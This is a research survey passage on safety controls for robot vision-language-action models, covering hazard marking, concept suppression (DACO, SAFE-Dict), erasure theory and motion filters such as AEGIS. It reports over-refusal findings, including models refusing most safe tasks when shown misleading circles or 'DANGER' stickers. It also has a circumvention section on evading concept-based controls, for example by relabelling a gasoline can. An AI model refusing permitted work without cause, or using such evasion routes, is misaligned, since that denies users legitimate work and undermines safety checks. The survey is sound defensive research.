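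Across three tasks on a real robot arm, StageCraft raised the success of π0.5 and SmolVLA by 40 points on average. Some of the objects physically obstructed the task, which editing the image could not have fixed. StageCraft intervened less when the policy was better. In simulation, it removed about three objects per episode for a weak policy, whose success rose from 0% to 66%, and about one for a strong policy, which reached 98%.

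The clean-up added about 200 seconds to each task. When the researchers left the grouping procedure out of the prompt, the model chose to remove a cup that the task required in 12 of the 25 episodes they examined. The test objects included a cloth and a plush toy, but moving a hot pan or an open bottle of bleach could be the most dangerous part of the job.

### Marking a hazard instead of hiding it

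The opposite approach is to make the hazard in the image stand out. In *SAVeS*, Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026) drew coloured circles on images of household scenes and measured whether vision-language models refused unsafe instructions. The models gave written answers about single images, so the results apply to agents that plan in language and to guardrails, but only indirectly to VLAs.

Each instruction in their tests comes with a safe image and an unsafe one. For example, putting the items on the counter into a glass jar is fine if they are candies, but dangerous if they are laundry detergent pods and the jar is labeled for children. The researchers wrote 60 such scenarios and took 67 more from an existing benchmark, MSSBench-Embodied. A separate model graded the answers, checking whether each refusal named the actual hazard. The table shows the results for one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B,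 on MSSBench-Embodied.

| Circles on the image | Refused in unsafe scenes | Named the real hazard | Refused in safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| Red | 73.1% | 28.4% | 38.8% |
| White | 41.8% | 19.4% | 14.9% |
| White on the relevant object, red on unrelated ones | 83.6% | 0.0% | 80.6% |

The model's refusals depended more on the colour of the circles than on the danger. The red and white circles marked the same places, but red produced far more refusals. With red circles on unrelated objects, the model refused safe and unsafe tasks almost equally often and never named the real hazard.

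The result for red circles also depended on the wording of the prompt, which told the model to focus on red circles. When the prompt mentioned circles but no colour, refusals in unsafe scenes fell from 73.1% to 46.3%.

The model still took the scene into account somewhat. Without circles, it refused unsafe tasks 19 points more often than safe ones, and with red circles in the right places, the gap grew to 34 points. Correctly placed circles helped it distinguish unsafe tasks from safe ones, but also made it more likely to refuse both.

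With written labels, it was much easier to make the larger Qwen3-VL-32B raise a false alarm than overlook a real hazard. On the researchers' own scenarios, a sticker reading "DANGER" raised the model's refusals in safe scenes from 23.3% to 91.7%, while a "SAFE" sticker lowered its refusals in unsafe scenes only from 86.7% to 85.0%.

Some larger commercial models from 2025 made better use of the circles. On MSSBench-Embodied, GPT-5 originally named the real hazard in 44.8% of unsafe scenes. Adding circles and a prompt to focus on them raised this to 70.1%, while its refusal rate in safe scenes rose by only 7.5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused unsafe tasks much more often with the circles, but it named the hazard barely more often, and its refusal rate in safe scenes rose from 20.9% to 49.3%.

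In a real home, software would have to find the hazard before it could mark it. Hinojosa and colleagues tried this with a second model that rated the risk of each object and circled the three riskiest. On MSSBench-Embodied, refusals of unsafe tasks rose slightly for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 34.3% to 38.8%, but fell for Qwen3-VL-32B, from 31.3% to 25.0%. The second model's ability to detect hazards therefore limits the benefit of marking. If it could detect them reliably, it could block the task directly, without relying on the first model to interpret a red circle correctly.

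## Can a visual concept be turned down or up inside the network?

Software can change how strongly a network represents a concept such as "knife" without altering the camera image. Unlike inpainting, suppression can weaken a concept partly. But it works only if the chosen direction represents the concept and nothing else in the network also represents it.

Most experiments on vision encoders aim to classify or describe images better. Researchers have tested SAFE-Dict as a safety control on VLAs, but it edits the fused state rather than the vision encoder. It greatly reduced how many dangerous instructions simulated robots carried out. However, the danger in those tests came from the wording of the instructions, so the results show little about weakening what a robot sees.

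### Steering a vision encoder

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, introduced a method called Visual Sparse Steering. They applied it to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its activation with the activations for the names of possible classes. An SAE first identifies the active features c in the image's activation x. The software then decodes these features twice, once unchanged and once with all of them multiplied by γ, and adds the difference to x:

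v = D(γc) − D(c), and then x̂ = x + λv, rescaled to the length of x

Here D is the SAE's decoder and λ sets the size of the step. The method selects no particular concept. Because the decoder is linear apart from a fixed offset b, which is close to the average training activation, the step works out as

x + λv = x + α(x − b) + αε, with α = λ(γ − 1)

The middle term pushes the image away from the average, which makes its distinctive features more prominent. The last term adds the SAE's reconstruction error ε, which doesn't help.

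The largest improvement was on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where the accuracy of one version of CLIP rose from 63.96% to 68.08%. On two other sets, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points. These gains came with an SAE trained on the same kind of images. When Chatzoudis and colleagues applied an SAE trained on other images to photographs of aircraft, accuracy fell from 24.87% to 18.57%.

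They prevented this loss by measuring the reconstruction error for each image and skipping the edit when the error was too large. At a strict threshold, the software skipped the edit for every aircraft photograph, and accuracy returned to 24.87%. That is a sensible fallback for a classifier, but a safety control with the same rule would skip the edit in unfamiliar kitchens and leave the hazard unreduced.

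Choosing the right features matters more than amplifying them all. The gain on CIFAR-100 reached 21.44 points when the true labels of similar images were used to decide which features to strengthen. An SAE learns features that help it rebuild an activation, and these may represent background or texture instead of the object that matters.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored each of the 65,536 features in an SAE for a CLIP encoder on interpretability and steerability. The interpretability score measures how closely the images that activate a feature match a word. To measure steerability, they forced the feature to a high value while a vision-language model received a blank white image, asked the model to name what it saw in one word, and compared the answer with the feature's label. Forcing on a feature labelled "file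 cabinet", for example, produced the answer "fax". Only about 19% of features scored above average on both measures.

The SAE also had no feature for 27–45% of the concepts in two lists based on ImageNet, even though it was trained on ImageNet images. Someone who wants to suppress "gasoline" may therefore find no feature for it.

Their remedy, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, deletes the least useful features, keeps 30,000, and trains additional ones for concepts the user names. Averaged over three models, interpretability improved by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. Deleting features makes the SAE worse at rebuilding activations, and the new features have to make up for that loss. The new features matched their words better than the surviving old ones but steered the model slightly less well, scoring 0.231 compared with 0.263 on a scale from 0 to 1.

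All of these steering tests turned a concept on, and none removed one from a crowded scene. If a real knife activates a dozen features, turning on just one of them over a blank image can still work, but setting that one to zero would leave the other eleven active.

### Suppressing harmful concepts in chat models

In *DACO*, Luo, Yang and colleagues removed concepts from the activations of vision-language chat models, aiming to make the models refuse harmful requests. They took about 15,000 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words, and retrieved captioned photographs that matched each concept and others that did not. A concept's direction is the average activation for the matching examples minus the average for the rest. They used these directions to initialize a sparse autoencoder (SAE) before training it, and then to label its features as desirable, undesirable or neither. While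 the model writes the first 50 tokens of its answer, DACO removes the undesirable features and adds a fixed amount of each desirable one.

The safety score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on a set of jailbreak prompts rose from 0.543 to 0.841. A score of 1 would mean that a judging model rated every answer safe. Accuracy on MMMU, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, fell from 54.6% to 52.1%. The model refused 11% of harmless requests, up from 9%, and took 14.62% longer per token.

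A simpler method, which adds and subtracts the same 20 directions for every input, reached a safety score of only 0.675 and lowered MMMU accuracy to 44.1%. DACO probably did better because its SAE first measures how active each undesirable feature is and removes only that amount.

DACO edits layers 15 to 19 of the language part of the model, where image and text have already mixed, and the concepts it treats as undesirable include abstractions such as "violence". It therefore changes how the model responds as well as how it represents the picture. In one example, a user asked for a brochure promoting a beach to families, and the photograph included cigarettes. With DACO, the model warned about smoking before writing the brochure.

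The result may not carry over to robots. A chat model has already learned to refuse and to warn, so an edit can bring out that behaviour. A VLA trained only on demonstrations may have no such behaviour to bring out, as π0.5's failure to follow "do not" instructions suggests.

### The nearest test on a robot policy

No published study appears to have tested an edit to the vision encoder as a safety control on a robot. The closest experiment is in *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026). The VLA was instructed to pick up one of two objects at opposite ends of a table. The researchers looked for the smallest set of feature edits that would redirect the arm's predicted reach to the other object, without changing the image or the instruction. They compared an ordinary SAE with variants in which each feature is a group of three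 numbers, which suits quantities such as position.

The edit needed about one feature near the end of the network, where it reads out the action, and two to four at the word for the object. It needed more at the positions that hold the camera image, from 16 to 36 depending on the kind of SAE. In scenes not used to choose the features, these small sets reproduced at least 79% of the effect of copying in the whole activation.

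The network thus seems to spread the object's appearance over many features but represent the destination compactly. Suppressing a single visual feature could easily miss most of the object. A single edit close to the action can redirect the arm, but it changes a decision rather than what the robot sees. These figures cover only the first predicted chunk of motion, and the edits moved a reach from one harmless object to another, so they don't show that a robot would leave a suppressed hazard alone.

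### How SAFE-Dict works

SAFE-Dict, from Wen and colleagues, has one stage that builds a dictionary of concepts and another that runs each time the robot acts. The default settings appear in brackets.

1. A vision-language model lists the objects in the VLA's training scenes, which provides the concepts (128).
2. A language model writes short instructions that each feature one concept (40 per concept), such as carrying a gasoline container to the garage. It also gives each concept a danger weight w between 0 and 1.
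3. The VLA processes each sentence with an image, and the software records the activation h at the last layer. The first principal component of a concept's activations, which is the direction along which they vary most, becomes that concept's direction u.
4. At run time, the software approximates the current h as a weighted sum of a few of these directions. The weights z are the concepts' strengths.
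5. It adds up the strengths of the harmful concepts, each multiplied by its danger weight.
6. If the total exceeds a threshold τ (0.85), it reduces the riskiest k concepts (8) by a fraction γ (0.6).
7. It rebuilds the activation and passes it on to produce the action.

With the directions u as the columns of a matrix D, steps 4 to 7 are

z = the vector that minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + α‖z‖₁ + β‖z‖₂²

s = Σ wᵢ|zᵢ|, summed over the harmful concepts

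zᵢ′ = (1 − γ)zᵢ for the k largest values of wᵢ|zᵢ| if s > τ, and zᵢ′ = zᵢ otherwise

h′ = Dz′ + (h − Dz)

The α term pushes most strengths to zero, so that the software attributes h to a few concepts, and the β term keeps the solution stable when directions overlap. Making α a hundred times smaller raised the success rate of one set of attacks from 6% to 60%. The score uses absolute values because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

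The last line adds back h − Dz, the part of the activation that the dictionary can't express. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) left this part out by replacing OpenVLA's activation with an SAE's reconstruction. Although they altered no features, success on LIBERO fell from 68.0% to 34.8% when they did this at the last layer, and to almost nothing at three earlier layers. OpenVLA rounds each part of a movement to one of 256 values, so a small error can lead to the wrong value, and such errors build up over an episode. π0.5, which produces continuous motions, still succeeded more than 95% of the time.

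Step 3 may have a weakness, because a principal component normally describes how the sentences about gasoline differ from one another, for instance pouring as opposed to carrying, while what they share shows up in their average activation. Wen and colleagues checked what their directions track by retrieving, for each of seven concepts, the ten unseen episodes in which its direction was strongest. About 88% matched the concept, compared with 26% for random directions. This is reassuring, but the annotators judged each match from both the picture and the task description, so the check can't distinguish a robot that sees gasoline from one that has only received the word.

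### A worked example, and the problem of relations

Suppose the instruction is to put the gasoline can on the stove and only two harmful concepts are active. The strengths and weights in this example are invented.

| Concept | Strength z | Danger weight w | Contribution | After cutting gasoline by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Stove | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
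| Score | | | 1.01 | 0.52 |

The score of 1.01 exceeds the threshold of 0.85, so the software intervenes. If it is set to reduce only the riskiest concept, gasoline's strength drops from 0.9 to 0.36 and the score falls to 0.52. With the default of eight concepts, it also reduces the stove, and the score falls to 0.40.

In this example, gasoline reaches the threshold only when the stove is added, so the sum can respond to a dangerous combination. But the danger comes from the gasoline being *on* a lit stove, and a list of separate objects has no entry for "on". An instruction to move the gasoline can away from the stove involves the same two concepts, so it could get the same score, and the edit would then hinder the action that makes the kitchen safer. Adding entries for combinations would be laborious, since 128 concepts form 8,128 pairs, even without distinguishing "on" from "next to".

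It is also uncertain whether the edit changes what the robot perceives. For π0.5, SAFE-Dict may be closer to a control on what the robot decides. Jin and colleagues note that π0.5 discards the final output of its vision-language backbone, so an edit to the last activation before the action presumably takes place in the action expert, where the activation-injection experiments found specific movements.

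### What SAFE-Dict prevented and what it cost

Wen and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks. They used VLAs only on Libero-Harm, which adds hazards to the instructions of ordinary LIBERO tasks. On the other three, they used vision-language models that choose actions or write plans. BadRobot hides harmful intent in instructions, RoboPair interferes with how a model turns a prompt into actions, and IS-Bench contains long household tasks in which hazards arise along the way.

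| Benchmark and model | Measure | No defence | SAFE-Dict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-Harm, OpenVLA | Attack success | 84.7% | 7.8% |
| Libero-Harm, OpenVLA | Success on harmless tasks | 78.6% | 75.8% |
| Libero-Harm, π0.5 | Attack success | 86.3% | 9.1% |
| Libero-Harm, π0.5 | Success on harmless tasks | 79.4% | 76.9% |
| BadRobot, Llama-3.2-Vision | Attack success | 73.8% | 6.3% |
| RoboPair, LLaVA | Attack success | 50.3% | 19.5% |
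| IS-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL | Task success | 66.5% | 59.2% |

Attack success is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the unsafe task. For OpenVLA, SAFE-Dict reduced attack success by 77 points and lowered success on harmless tasks by less than 3 points. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt did worse on both measures, as 41.2% of attacks still succeeded and the agent completed only 67.4% of harmless tasks.

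These effects are large, but they concern instructions that name the hazard, such as putting a "poisoned" mug on a plate. The sentences that define the dictionary name the hazard too. The harder case, in which the user says "put the can on the stove" and only the label on the can reveals the gasoline, remains untested. The edit might have a different effect there. Weakening "gasoline" when the instruction names it may leave the policy without a clear target. If the instruction says only "can", the robot still has a target but has less information about what is in it.

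It is also unclear how the edit prevents the unsafe act. Attack success, like the hazard success rate, falls when the robot is merely clumsy. In one variant, the researchers gave every concept, including harmless ones, the same weight, and attacks still succeeded only 8.4% of the time. The dangerous concept may usually have been among the eight strongest, or any sufficiently large disturbance may spoil the task. Weakening random directions by the same amount would help distinguish these explanations.

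The weights helped preserve useful behaviour. Task success on IS-Bench was 59.2% for the normal version and 52.1% for the equal-weight variant.

Wen and colleagues use a different test to argue that the edit is specific. When they weakened only the gasoline concept, unsafe behaviour on gasoline tasks fell by 63.5 points, while success on matched harmless tasks fell by 1.7. However, gasoline was absent from those harmless tasks or posed no danger in them, so the score may rarely have reached the threshold for triggering the edit. The comparison shows that the trigger is selective, but it shows less about what the edit does once triggered.

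The loss in performance was larger on IS-Bench, where task success fell by 7.3 points. The benchmark's safety measure, the share of triggered safety goals that the agent met, rose from 42.0% to 57.8%. The paper also reports that the agent completed 72.5% of tasks while meeting every safety condition. By the paper's own definitions, this figure can't exceed overall task success, which was 59.2%, so it isn't reliable evidence of how well the agent combined safety with usefulness.

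Protection was weaker when the dictionary was built on a different benchmark. With Qwen2.5-VL, a dictionary built on Libero-Harm reduced attack success on that benchmark from 73.4% to 10.9%, while one built on IS-Bench reduced it only to 27.6%. Many concepts evidently carry over, but not enough to match the protection of a dictionary built on the same benchmark. A household robot would be in a similar position, since nobody can build its dictionary from the exact kitchen where it will work.

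### How a suppressed concept can return

Networks often carry the same information in several features, so if one is suppressed, the others may still guide the robot. Grant and colleagues switched off single SAE features in five VLAs and measured task success. This had no effect in 28–92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. They attribute this to redundancy, which is consistent with the redirection experiment, where 16 to 36 features were needed at the image positions. But some of the features may have been irrelevant to the task, so the percentages don't directly measure how often other features compensated.

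In other places, one feature can be too important to touch. In the action pathways of π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, at most layers, at least 40% of the combinations lowered success by 50 points or more. Jin and colleagues found the same contrast within π0.5, where the vision-language backbone barely responded to changes in single features, while the action expert collapsed. An engineer may therefore find that an edit on the seeing side does too little and a similar edit on the acting side does too much. (Steering the expert is a way of changing the policy itself.)

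A removed concept can also be inferred again from correlated cues. A gasoline can is often red, has a spout and sits in a garage. If an edit removes "gasoline" but leaves these cues, later layers may still be able to infer what the object is. Removing the cues as well would impair performance on tasks that involve other red cans.

A concept suppressed in the vision encoder can also return through the instruction. Editing the encoder doesn't affect the word "gasoline" in the user's request, and some policies reach for a remembered location based on the object's name alone. Editing the fused state should work better, because it already combines the words and the image. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) found signs that pictures and words for the same thing activate some of the same features in the vision-language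 model LLaVA. If VLAs share features in this way, suppressing one could weaken a concept whether it comes from the image or the instruction. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary, and gives examples but no measurements.

Finally, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only dangers that someone could anticipate and put into words. More dictionary entries of the same kind add little protection against a danger that none of them describes. Enlarging the dictionary from 32 to 128 concepts reduced the success rate of BadRobot attacks from 10.8% to 6.0%, but doubling it again reduced the rate only to 5.7%. Task success on IS-Bench fell from 62.8% to 58.3% over the same range.

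### What erasure theory guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) defines linear guardedness, one criterion for whether an edit has removed a concept from an activation. Let X be the activation and Z a label for whether gasoline is present. X linearly guards Z if no linear predictor, of the form b + Wx, can predict Z better than the best constant prediction. This must hold for every error penalty that is a convex function of the prediction.

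The condition is equivalent to a statement about averages:

E[X | gasoline] = E[X | no gasoline]

LEACE does this by multiplying the activation by a matrix and adding a constant. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that LEACE changes the activations less, measured by average squared distance, than any other edit of this form that achieves the same result.

This guarantee is exact, but it covers only linear predictors. Suppose one number in the activation is always 0 without gasoline, and is −1 or +1 equally often with it. The average is 0 in both cases, so a linear predictor gains no information from that number. But squaring it gives 1 whenever gasoline is present and 0 otherwise. The layers of a neural network are nonlinear and can perform operations like this.

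The averages also come from a sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that the guarantee holds for the data used to fit the edit but may not hold for new data, such as images from another kitchen.

Leakage can occur even if everything after the edit is simple. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) considers a log-linear classifier, which turns a linear score for each option into a probability, working on erased activations. Under certain assumptions, the classifier's output can't reveal the erased concept if there are only two options, but with more options it can reveal the concept completely. OpenVLA chooses among 256 values for each part of a movement, so the two-option result doesn't apply to it. Only an experiment can show whether its movements would leak a concept.

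Some methods also aim to keep nonlinear predictors from recovering the concept. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), earlier methods that trained a network against an adversary often erased the concept incompletely and had limited guarantees. The paper offers a stronger guarantee for an autoencoder that can rebuild the activation from two statistically independent parts, the concept and everything else. In practice, a network has to learn that separation from data.

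It is also difficult to test whether any trace of an erased concept remains. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes an edit after which small neural networks did no better than guessing at the erased concept. Another type of classifier still identified it with about 80% accuracy. After a further step simplified the activations, the neural networks reached similar accuracy, so they had failed earlier because they were hard to train. A robot developer therefore can't conclude that a concept is gone just because one detector fails to find it.

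None of these guarantees covers SAFE-Dict, which leaves 40% of each chosen concept's strength in place and does not try to equalise averages. It may still be useful, because the theory concerns what a newly trained predictor could extract, whereas a robot's policy is fixed after training and may not use the traces that remain. Even perfect erasure would not make a robot safe, because the theory does not limit where the arm puts the can.

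### Deliberate circumvention

An attacker can exploit the same gaps in this kind of control. If the control relies on a fixed list of concepts, the attacker can look for a hazard outside the list. If it acts only above a threshold, the attacker can look for a harmful request that stays below it. If it edits only the vision encoder, the attacker can still attack through the instruction.

The attacks in BadRobot and RoboPair come from existing benchmarks and are not adaptive. Even so, 19.5% of RoboPair attacks succeeded, only slightly fewer than the 20.25% that succeeded against an earlier defence called CCE. Wen and colleagues also exclude failures of perception from the method's scope. If someone pastes a soup label over the word "gasoline" on the can, the network may never represent gasoline strongly enough for the control to detect it.

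## How do checks on plans and motions work?

An engineer can also check the output action instead of changing the image or the activations. For a VLA, the usual check is a safety filter that slows or redirects the arm near an obstacle. For an agent that writes a plan, the usual check is a set of rules about which steps are allowed, where, and in what order. In simulation, motion filters have cut collisions from more than 80% of episodes to about 30%. But these checks prevent only the harms that a person or model has expressed as a distance or a rule.

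### A speed limit near obstacles

Most recent safety filters for VLAs use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state x, such as its position, that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set contains every state where

h(x) ≥ 0

To keep the robot in this set, the filter limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. At the limit it must not fall, and beyond the limit it must rise. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which restricts ḣ only at the limit. Extending a looser form of the restriction to the whole safe set makes the robot slow down gradually. It also brings the robot back if noise or a modelling error has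 pushed it out.

At each step, the filter looks for the command u that satisfies this condition and is closest to the policy's own command u₀:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

If u₀ already satisfies the condition, the robot carries it out unchanged. Choosing the action this way means solving a quadratic program, which a computer can do in milliseconds or less at this size. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*.

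Suppose the arm is 10 cm from a vase and must stay at least 4 cm away, so h = 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 m. If α(h) = 2h per second, the arm may approach at no more than 2 × 0.06 = 0.12 m/s. A command to approach at 0.30 m/s is too fast, so the filter cuts it to 0.12 m/s. The table shows the filter's output for the same command at other distances.

| Distance to the vase | h | Fastest allowed approach | The 0.30 m/s command becomes |
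|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.21 m | 0.42 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0.06 m | 0.12 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0.01 m | 0.02 m/s | 0.02 m/s |
| 4 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 cm | −0.01 m | None | A retreat at 0.02 m/s |

If the policy keeps commanding 0.30 m/s from 10 cm away, the 6 cm of spare distance shrinks to about 0.8 cm after one second and never reaches zero. The filter restricts only motion towards the vase, so the arm can still move sideways at full speed to get past it.

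The constant in α determines how early the filter starts changing commands. With α(h) = 10h, the filter would leave the 0.30 m/s command unchanged until the arm was 7 cm from the vase. With a larger constant, the filter interferes less with the task but leaves less room for error.

If the vase stands directly between the arm and its goal, the command may contain no sideways motion, so the arm stops when the filter removes the motion toward the vase. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) is about this problem, in which the filter creates resting points away from the goal.

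### From a camera image to an obstacle

To calculate h, the filter needs the obstacle's position and shape, but a VLA receives only images. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, bridge this gap with AEGIS, a filter that works with an existing VLA and needs no retraining:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
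2. An object detector finds that object in the image and draws a box around it.
3. Depth cameras turn the pixels in the box into points in space. Software discards stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest.
4. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper. The distance between the two ellipsoids is h.
5. Before each motion, the filter solves the quadratic program and sends the corrected command to the arm.

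The instruction matters in the first step because the robot has to touch some objects. If the filter treated the bowl as an obstacle, the robot could never pick it up.

AEGIS names and measures the obstacle once, at the start of the task, because those steps are slow. The filter takes 0.356 milliseconds per motion. Speed matters because, as Li and colleagues point out, a correct safety decision can come too late to help. The filter's speed also lets it check every motion in a chunk against the arm's current position, which partly removes the blind spot between images. But AEGIS would still miss a child's hand that arrived after the task began.

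Objects in ordinary LIBERO scenes are rarely in the arm's way, so Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO by adding everyday objects as obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. The obstacle is near the target object in level I and in the arm's path in level II. The benchmark has 32 scenarios with 50 episodes each, for a total of 1,600. A collision does not end an episode, so a robot can knock something over and still complete its task.

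They tested AEGIS on π0.5, once with the gripper free only to change position and once with rotation as well.

| Measure | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision, position only | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Task success, position only | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Episodes without a collision, with rotation | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task success, with rotation | 57.8% | 67.5% |

### Why a filter can raise task success

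A filter that overrides the policy can also help it succeed, because a collision can spoil the task. The arm may get stuck against the obstacle, or knock it over so that it hides the target.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) breaks the position-only figures down by task and level, and the breakdown supports this explanation. In the four tasks where the robot puts a grocery item into a basket, AEGIS raised success from 36.5% to 84.0% when the obstacle stood near the target, but only from 71.0% to 76.5% when it stood in the arm's path. With the obstacle near the target, π0.5 alone had succeeded in only 6% and 0% of episodes in two of the four tasks.

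The filter can also lower success rates, which fell from 54.3% to 46.3% on the longest tasks when rotation was allowed. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm to positions the policy rarely encountered in training, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy's commands may become erratic. A policy that has memorised particular movements would be especially vulnerable, since each correction moves the arm off the memorised path. There are more chances for this to happen in long tasks.

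A later test of AEGIS reproduced the reduction in collisions more closely than the gain in task success. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) ran AEGIS on the same benchmark but used a different model to name the obstacle. Collisions fell from 83.44% of episodes to 30.75%, almost exactly as Hu and colleagues had found with rotation allowed. Task success rose by about 5 points, from 60.00% to 64.88%, compared with nearly 10 in the original test.

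The benchmark counts an episode as a collision if the obstacle moves more than 1 mm, even if the robot never touches it directly. Some of the remaining collisions are therefore very slight.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, but the proof assumes that AEGIS has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose both bodies. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception errors. Other parts of the arm can also hit things, because AEGIS protects only the gripper.

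### Correcting the path while the policy generates it

AEGIS corrects a motion after the policy has chosen it, which can produce a large correction at the last moment. English and colleagues instead correct the whole chunk of motions while π0.5 is still generating it.

π0.5 refines random noise into ten motions over ten rounds. After each round, software adds up the proposed motions to predict where the gripper will be at each point. It then checks every predicted position j against the one before it:

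hⱼ ≥ (1 − γ)hⱼ₋₁

With γ = 0.9, if one position leaves 6 cm to spare, the next must leave at least 0.6 cm. When a position fails the check, the software finds the smallest change to the chunk that makes the position pass, then sends the changed chunk to the next round. The policy can then adapt the remaining motions to the correction. The arm starts to turn while the obstacle is still some distance away.

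With position-only control on SafeLIBERO, this method avoided collisions in 82.81% of episodes and completed 81.62% of tasks, compared with 77.85% and 68.13% for AEGIS. On the longest tasks, success rose from 43.75% to 76.75%.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions directly from the simulator, while AEGIS estimated them from images. Better information about obstacles may explain the small advantage in avoiding collisions. It is less likely to explain the large gain on long tasks, where the two methods avoided collisions about equally often (in 82.50% and 79.63% of episodes). That gain fits the idea that corrections do less damage when the policy can adjust to them.

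The method also has drawbacks. An average episode took 300 time steps, up from 262 with AEGIS. In one grocery task, the method avoided collisions in only 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS, perhaps because the simple shapes in its collision model left too little room for the gripper.

### Obstacles that move

If someone moves an obstacle during a task, an ellipsoid fitted around it at the start keeps the robot away from a space that is now empty. Running a large vision-language model before every motion would be too slow, because naming the hazard took about 1.1 seconds on the laptop Agarwal tested, and the robot needs a new command every 0.05 seconds.

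*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that step by reading the robot's current target from the VLA itself. An attention head is a small part of a network that determines how strongly one piece of information draws on others. In π0.5, the researchers found a head whose attention falls mainly on the object the robot is about to reach for. Their filter, KNOWS, exempts that object and treats all others as obstacles. When no object stands out clearly, it exempts none. A smaller vision model tracks where everything is.

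Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds, and the whole process takes 49, just within the 50 available. KNOWS is a decision-side control because it changes only the command, although it relies on the network's internal encoding of the scene.

Park and colleagues added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the episode. They compared KNOWS with a filter that was given one obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, the fixed filter had collisions in 71% of these episodes and KNOWS in 27%. When the obstacles stayed still, the fixed filter had collisions in 21% of episodes and KNOWS in 27%. KNOWS had to work out the obstacle's position from images, while the fixed filter got it from the simulator.

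KNOWS might also catch an error described earlier, in which π0.5 locates the requested object but moves the arm toward a remembered place. If a different object is there, KNOWS would treat it as an obstacle and keep the gripper away. Park and colleagues did not test this, and they chose the attention head using only four episodes.

Agarwal's filter names and measures the hazard using the same steps as AEGIS, then follows it by tracking small patches of the camera image. The tracking takes a few milliseconds and updates the ellipsoid's position every five motions. The method assumes that the hazard slides across the table without turning much or changing height, so it would work better for a pushed glass than for a waving hand.

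### Protecting more than the gripper

A robot reaching for a dish can complete the task and still knock over a glass with its forearm. Agarwal therefore encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids, each with its own barrier condition. The filter searches for the smallest change to the command that satisfies all five conditions.

In tests with one stationary and five moving hazards, collisions occurred in 65.62% of episodes without a filter and 27.27% with the filter, compared with 35.74% for AEGIS on the same episodes. With the filter, the share of episodes in which the robot completed its task without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. Overall task success fell only slightly, from 62.93% to 61.38%.

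Wider protection also leaves the arm less room to move. In scenes with stationary hazards, protecting the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper lowered collisions from 31.31% to 25.19%. But the robot avoided the hazard without completing its task in 21.94% of episodes, compared with 1.50% without any filter.

Agarwal also tested the filter on a small physical arm. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, and completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without. The sample is small, but the pattern matches the simulation.

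*VLPSA* (2026) extends protection to the whole arm and to whatever the robot is holding, because a pan or a knife sticks out beyond the gripper. *VLPSA* also criticises using one ellipsoid for each obstacle. An ellipsoid around an open box, for example, also blocks off the space inside the box, which can leave the robot with few permitted motions.

When no command satisfies every condition, KNOWS makes an emergency stop, while Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original command and records the event. The filter can therefore let a dangerous motion through when the arm has the least room to maneuver, so Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions as a test result, not a guarantee. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the hazard stays still, measurements are exact and correction is continuous, and none of these assumptions holds for a real arm near a moving object.

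### Turning safety rules into logic

A motion filter has no information about the purpose of a movement, but a written plan often reveals it.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which adapts general rules to a particular place. The robot's designer writes rules in ordinary language, such as "do not harm others" and "stay away from hazardous areas". As the robot explores, it builds a map of regions, the routes between them and the objects in each one. A language model then interprets each rule for that map. The model never receives the user's instruction, so the user cannot manipulate it directly.

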